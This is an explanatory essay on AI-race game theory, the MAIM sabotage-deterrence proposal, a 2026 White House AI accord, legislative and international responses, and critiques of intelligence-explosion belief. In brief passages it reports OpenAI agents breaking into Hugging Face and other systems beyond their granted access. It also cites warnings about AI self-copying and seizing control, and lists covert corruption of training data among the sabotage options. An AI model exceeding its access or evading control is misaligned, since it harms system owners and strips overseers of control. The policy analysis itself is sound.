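Leaders who value dominance at 20 do better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the leaders of both states value it this highly, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and each state gets −28, instead of the 0 it would get if neither raced.

Leaders who value dominance at 5 race only if they expect their rival to race, like the two cautious AI companies in the earlier example. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, both states racing or both holding back, because in either case neither state can do better by changing course alone.

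With a 10% risk of losing control, racing against a rival that holds back is the better choice only if dominance is worth more than about 11. With a 20% risk, dominance must be worth more than 25. If racing together were dangerous enough, holding back would be best even against a rival that races. With dominance valued at 5, this requires a joint race to have more than a 42% chance of ending in loss of control. Lauwaert (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

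Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks either side could too easily break it and race through an intelligence explosion before the other reacted. The game partly supports him, because in the trust dilemma a state should hold back only if it is at least 79% sure its rival is doing the same. But inspections that raised each side's confidence from 60% to 90% would make holding back the rational choice, so his objection is a reason both to doubt treaties and to work on inspections.

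*The Manhattan Trap* argues against an AI race because the conditions that would make it worth winning, such as an intelligence explosion, would also make it most dangerous. A government that accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore can't consistently use it to estimate the benefits of winning and a less dramatic forecast to estimate the risks.

### Threatening to sabotage the winner

A state that is falling behind can also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists such a conflict, which might turn nuclear, as one of three dangers for the United States, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI.

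*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack as a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang, now at Meta, was then the head of Scale AI, a data company. They think that fully automated AI research at full speed would probably end in a loss of control, and that if it didn't, the winner could threaten every other state's survival. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.

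They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

- spying on the developer's staff and messages
- secretly corrupting training data or the model itself
- openly hacking a data centre's cooling or power supply
- bombing the data centre
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The paper argues that this standoff already exists, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The paper also rejects a project modelled on the Manhattan Project for this reason, since China could watch the site by satellite and would not wait quietly for the United States to finish.

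In the game above, the threat of sabotage can remove the incentive to race. Leaders who value dominance at 20 gain 8 on average by racing alone. If they would lose 10 when their project is sabotaged, they lose on average by racing once sabotage is more than 44% likely to succeed.

But deterrence requires both sides to know what would provoke an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence needs clear limits that rivals can monitor, along with the ability and the will to enforce them. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but automated research increases gradually, and it isn't obvious whether a rival should attack when AI leads 50% of the work, when it leads 90%, or never. Foreign spies probably couldn't measure the pace more precisely than METR could from inside Anthropic.

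Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong without any interference, which gives saboteurs cover. But if the developers blame a software bug, they will fix the supposed bug and try again, undeterred. If they recognise an attack, they may retaliate. Bombing a data centre would be a dramatic escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that even past examples of sabotage come mostly from wartime.

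*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that security good enough to keep out hackers and saboteurs would be dangerously destabilising, because rivals could then threaten only missile strikes. MAIM therefore needs laboratories to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but open enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage them. It also depends on data centres being large and visible, but more efficient software could let a dangerous project run on fewer chips.

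To address some of these problems, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. They also suggest that AI inspectors could check what a data centre is training without revealing trade secrets. The inspections would help most, but states that accepted them would already have much of what a treaty needs. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a way to get rivals to negotiate than as a replacement for negotiation. The plan's own defenders say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that the standoff should not last for decades.

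### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied mainly on AI companies to restrain themselves. In June 2026, the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In late September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

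On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of their models during training and use, especially for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently
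- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The text leaves open a stricter approach later, since "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

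The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim for each board committee to have met.

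None of the four commitments mentions automated AI research or the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues asked governments for visibility, constraint and adaptation. The accord offers some visibility, but mostly to company boards and to auditors the companies hire, and it provides no way to slow progress. Still, it could catch some dangers early because it covers models during training as well as after release. The companies also promise to prevent their models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

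The accord's title is weak evidence about whether the government expects superintelligence. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications wherever the law allows. An American official who uses the phrase may now mean an ordinary chatbot. In the order, Trump asked for a federal definition within 60 days.

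On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials to coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The group's report on the risks and opportunities is due in early February 2027. The administration has adopted the language of a race for superintelligence, but has not committed itself to Aschenbrenner's forecast or to the precautions he thought the US should use its lead to take.

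### Opposition from the left and the right

In the autumn of 2026, Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, as Common Dreams reported. The strongest response in Congress came from the left. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill would:

- prohibit the development and use of superintelligence
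- pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist
- create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI

In November, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to pass these measures along with a national moratorium on data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, also called for a pause and a ban, and said action could not wait until 2027. Sanders combines the fear of losing control with an older complaint about the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs", so a voter who doubts that an explosion is coming might still support his programme.

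The pause would do more than the ban to prevent an explosion, because the ban, like the Statement on Superintelligence, does not cover the automated research that might lead to one. A moratorium on new data centres would slow the growth in computing power, but a software-driven explosion could still happen in existing data centres. Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

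A pause in the United States alone also has the problem shown in the right-hand column of the game, where the United States ends up at −55 if China races. Berkeley statistician Will Fithian proposes to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. His plan avoids the problem only if the negotiations succeed before China gains much ground.

Some of Trump's allies want stricter controls on AI than he does. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal testing of advanced AI systems before their release. A year later, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios.

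Bannon and Hawley share Sanders's concern for workers and his distrust of large technology companies, but they also object to what they see as the industry's transhumanism. They see the danger as moral and religious as well as physical, and think an AI that worked as its makers intended could still be a threat. Successionists such as Sutton give them some reason to think so, although most people who build AI don't share his views.

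Members of this alliance can oppose the companies together more easily than they can agree on a particular policy. A lasting halt would probably need an agreement with China, and Bannon has for years been one of the Chinese government's fiercest critics in American politics. Sanders's new federal agency might also appeal less to conservatives who distrust Washington. The two sides could more easily agree on mandatory testing or on making companies liable for harm.

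### China and the United States

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative" of a race to superintelligence. China's published policies broadly fit this description. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council issued in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life, not to reach superintelligence first.

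Chinese officials do discuss losing control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, warns that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This is also one of the main fears in the Western debate, where it is usually tied to the theory of an intelligence explosion, but the framework does not present it as the result of one.

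Official documents are limited evidence of what a government intends, because a state that believed that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage might prefer not to announce it. Some Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. But if the Chinese government is not racing, whether American leaders should race depends on how much they value dominance, and racing could persuade China to join in.

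After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, which reported that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The difference in names may mean very little, given Trump's order on terminology.

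An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers without orders. It would do less to resolve the trust dilemma, because neither country would learn what the other was training. If the dialogue led to inspections or shared reports on automated research, it could start to give each country the confidence it needs to hold back.

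### The European Union

European Union documents describe the process behind an explosion in more detail, though in technical terms. The preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act mentions the risk of models that copy themselves or train other models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider when assessing serious risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

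This means developers should assess automated research, but it does not limit how much of it they may do. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. In a software-driven explosion, the most important models might run for months in an American data centre before anyone offered them to European customers.

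## Who says the idea is itself an ideology?

Politicians who argue about an intelligence explosion mostly treat it as a forecast that may prove right or wrong, but some critics focus on the effects of believing it. They think the forecast draws money and attention away from people AI already harms, lets a few companies speak for humanity, and may help start the race it predicts.

### Seven movements in one acronym

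The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the word TESCREAL in 2023 for seven movements they regard as one family. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to fill space with new kinds of mind. The rationalists here are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.

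In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in AI take the goal of building AGI for granted. Their answer, as summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is that the values behind the goal come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They trace to the same movement the prejudices about race, class and disability that they say remain widespread among people building AGI. The paper divides eugenics into two waves, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Eugenicists in the first wave wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, while those in the second hope to improve people directly, with genetic engineering and other new technology.

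Much of the evidence concerns individuals. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all took part in the Extropians' discussions, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to their mailing list in 1996. Globaia, which has compiled the paper's evidence by movement, says that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. The claim is about the ideas driving the race for AGI, so it can be true even if some engineers don't hold them.

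*Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the supposedly universal "humanity" that AI will save or destroy leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

An idea can have disreputable origins and still be true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, and correlation is still a valid method. But an idea's origins can show where to look for a hidden assumption. Eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of intelligence, and Good also treated intelligence as something a machine can simply have more of. Chollet attacked that assumption without mentioning eugenics.

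The TESCREAL account of the idea's origins is also selective. Good, Minsky and Solomonoff came to the idea through mathematics and computing, decades before the Extropian movement existed. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the account "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

One objection is that the acronym groups people who reject each other's conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to ban research that Andreessen considers murderous to delay. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, replies that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, partly agrees, noting that both sides assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. An outsider would notice these similarities, just as a medieval peasant would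 notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, since both believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers.

You can't tell from the label "TESCREAList" whether someone wants to speed AI up or ban it, just as you can't tell from a senator's belief in voting how she will vote on taxes. Brennan, whose essay appeared in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, adds that many people accept one of the seven views and reject others.

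Torres's moral objection is that longtermists would sacrifice people alive today for trillions who may never exist. Some longtermist arguments do invite this objection. But people can care about extinction within their own lifetime without considering future generations. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research.

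The paper's best argument is about safety testing, not ancestry. According to its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test "undefined systems like 'AGI'" for safety. The makers of a medical scanner can list what it should do and check each item, but no such list exists for a machine meant to do anything. Yudkowsky could accept all of this. The argument supports building narrow tools instead, but that would not rule out an explosion, because a system whose only job was to improve training software would also be a narrow tool.

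### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a rival picture of the future rather than a history of the believers' ideas. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects both the utopian and the catastrophic visions because both treat AI as a separate species. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. A normal technology can still transform the world, and they expect AI to do so over decades.

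They get this timescale by treating the invention of new AI methods, the making of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan adds a last and slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric power gained little at first. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which they could do because electricity can go anywhere, and that took 40 years.

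Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from control. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be able to take power. They reply that people and organisations decide which accounts, machines and money a system may use, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

They want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm from any source, and to reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI would be hard to control. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, such measures would make things much worse, and AI's main dangers would resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that this is not a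 reason to oppose laws on existing harms such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that a technology can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. Slow diffusion also describes hospitals, which have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators, much better than it describes AI companies, which can use their own new models at once. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case that an explosion would reach most of the economy slowly, but a weaker one that it couldn't happen inside an AI company.

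The argument about control depends on how well people control AI systems in practice. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had more access than their developers meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, which better security can fix. But the fixes might not keep up if the systems improved ten times as fast.

### What Narayanan made of 2026

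Faster progress in AI does not by itself refute this view, which is about how technology changes society and allows for rapid gains in what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who adopted the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Given that qualification, someone who expects an explosion in 2028 can agree that AI is a normal technology until then, so the framework is not evidence that the explosion won't happen.

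Narayanan gave a more direct answer that September, when Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research. In a short post, Narayanan set out a chain of things that people were running together:

- handing a task to AI
- automating the task
- automating the whole process
- faster progress
- recursive self-improvement
- an intelligence explosion

None of these guarantees the next. His main precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies ship products moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the engineers are still needed. He expects research to go the same way, because AI can take over any task that someone can specify, while people do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

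He also worries that AI could make science as a whole less productive even while each scientist gets more done. If everyone consults the same few models, their ideas will grow more alike. Companies might not notice, because a researcher can see her own output rise every day, but real progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

METR's finding that the pace doubled at Anthropic is relevant to the middle of the chain. Automation does seem to have sped up progress there, with people still in charge. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

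Narayanan regards the human bottleneck as a safeguard as well as a limit. He argues that more capable AI need not mean less control, as long as people have enough points at which to check the process. A fully closed loop could remove those points, so he suggests regulating that loop directly, which he considers better than limiting computing power. He still doubts that an explosion is near, but on this point his view is close to that of Chan and colleagues, who fear one.

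### The likeness to religion

People had long compared belief in the Singularity to a religion, often as a joke or an insult. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, took the comparison seriously in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which deals mainly with Moravec and Kurzweil. He found that their work shares the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which the present world is a place of alienation, a radically better one is coming soon, and people will enter it in new and purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect those bodies to be robots or computers.

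Gebru and Torres make a similar comparison and stress that the same belief system offers both a paradise and an apocalypse. In *Transhumanism*, subtitled "eugenics for the digital age", the theologian Oliver Dürr follows them in tracing transhumanism back to eugenics.

The likeness helps explain how people behave. An approaching end makes daily work enormously important, so it can justify long hours, large donations and breaks with former friends. The likeness also explains why a movement can survive missed dates, as Yudkowsky's early supporters did when 2010 passed without a seed AI.

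The resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a sinful present and a fiery end, even though the missiles exist. Brennan adds that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and sees nothing sinister in that. Disbelief can be comforting too, particularly for people whose skills an explosion would make worthless. It is more useful to ask whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. Davidson did so after METR's report, explaining which stages of the loop now looked stronger to him and which looked barely stronger. Land seems less likely to give up his belief in response to new data.

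The comparison also points to a danger that would remain even if the forecast were right. *ASI as the New God* (2024) warns that people might treat a very capable AI's statements as infallible, especially if a single company controlled it and nobody outside the company could see how it worked. The paper recommends transparency and teaching the public to think critically.

Religious institutions have said less about the intelligence explosion than about human worth. In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that mentions the hopes and fears about superintelligence without judging how likely it is. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body and relationships, and that looking to a machine for what people should seek in God would be a form of idolatry. The ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention,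 the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took a similar position in 2019. It expected AI to far surpass many human abilities but denied that AI could ever equal a human being in worth.

Leaders of several other faiths met in Hiroshima in 2024 to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched with Microsoft, IBM and others. The document focuses on present conduct, such as transparency and impartiality. None of these texts depends on the intelligence explosion being a myth. The Vatican and the Southern Baptists reject the successionists' claim that greater intelligence means greater worth, and they could still reject it if superintelligent machines existed.

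### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from their concerns. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which describes the dispute, reports their suspicion that wealthy people fear extinction because it is the one AI disaster likely to affect them. Present harms fall mostly on minorities. An opinion piece in Undark argues that AI companies find it much easier to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with the damage their products already do.

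*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that hope can have the same effect as fear. If AGI will either save or destroy civilisation, building it carefully becomes a moral duty, and sacrifices today seem small compared with the future they are supposed to secure. The paper's examples include OpenAI's mission and Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe have this effect on the public. In three online experiments in the United States and Britain, some participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, some about its immediate harms and others about its benefits. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying there were 10,800 participants. The catastrophic headlines made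 people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. These immediate harms worried them more than catastrophe throughout. Gilardi told the University of Zurich, where both worked, that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a frightened public forgets about everything else. It can't show what years of such headlines would do. It also measures worry, and people can take on a second worry without giving up the first, whereas a legislature has limited time. Suppose a committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If superintelligence then becomes a public concern and takes up 40% of the committee's time on AI, present harms will get less time than before unless the total rises to at least 167 hours. Alarm about AI might well bring those extra hours, but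 the experiments don't show whether it does.

Whether the two causes compete also depends on the policy. Legal liability and outside audits can address both discrimination and loss of control, and the EU's AI Act covers both hiring software and self-copying models. Other policies address only one concern, such as checking hiring programs for racial bias or limiting automated research to slow an intelligence explosion.

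### Is it out of our hands?

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks there is little people can do if an explosion is possible. Smith (2026) writes in the subtitle of *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that the coming of AI puts humanity's destiny "(mostly) out of our hands". Introducing Naam's sceptical essay that September, he called himself agnostic about an explosion, but expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one.

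The comparison with animals gives some support to the claim that people could not control a superintelligence once it existed. This claim is easily confused with the claim that people cannot prevent or delay its creation, which the comparison does not support, because rabbits did not design, finance and build human beings. The second claim needs evidence about companies and governments, such as how well they could enforce a treaty.

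Critics of inevitability often describe it as a habit of thought. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds in the public statements of AI executives a belief that technology is an unstoppable force and the main cause of social change. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, shows how this works in two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. One is about ten times as long as the other and much more hedged, but Barkett finds the same moves in both:

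- The writer declines the role of prophet, then makes prophecies.
- AGI appears as the next stage of history or of moral progress.
- Real risks get a mention, inside a story that ends well.
- The writer's company seems indispensable, though nothing reminds the reader that it has something to sell.

According to Barkett, other futures drop out of view as a result. Neither essay considers slower development or development under different institutions, even to argue against them. The term "recursive self-improvement" can itself help to hide people's choices. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. At Anthropic that autumn, thousands of employees as well as Claude were doing the improving.

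Barkett studied what the essays do but did not test whether readers believed them. The essays are also dated. By September 2026 Amodei was publicly arguing for a slower pace, so the alternatives were being discussed again, though he still called a halt infeasible.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. Barkett draws on sociologists who study how promises about a technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy needed to fulfil them. For decades, for example, chip makers and their suppliers planned their work around the expectation that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and each company invested partly because it expected the others to keep up.

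*Whose Safety?* argues that the threat of apocalypse has spurred people to build AGI first instead of stopping them. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AGI's dangers, had perhaps done more than anyone to speed it up, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

The mechanism is clearest in the trust dilemma between two states, where each holds back only if it is confident the other will too. A writer who persuades both governments that a race is inevitable destroys that confidence and so causes the race, even though the technology, the dangers and the leaders' values have not changed.

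Belief in an intelligence explosion can bring in money, staff and chips, but it can't change how quickly ideas in AI research get harder to find. If *r* is well below 1, a software-driven explosion will not happen however many people expect it. If *r* is above 1, a government that doesn't believe in the explosion will still be exposed to a rival that has automated its research.
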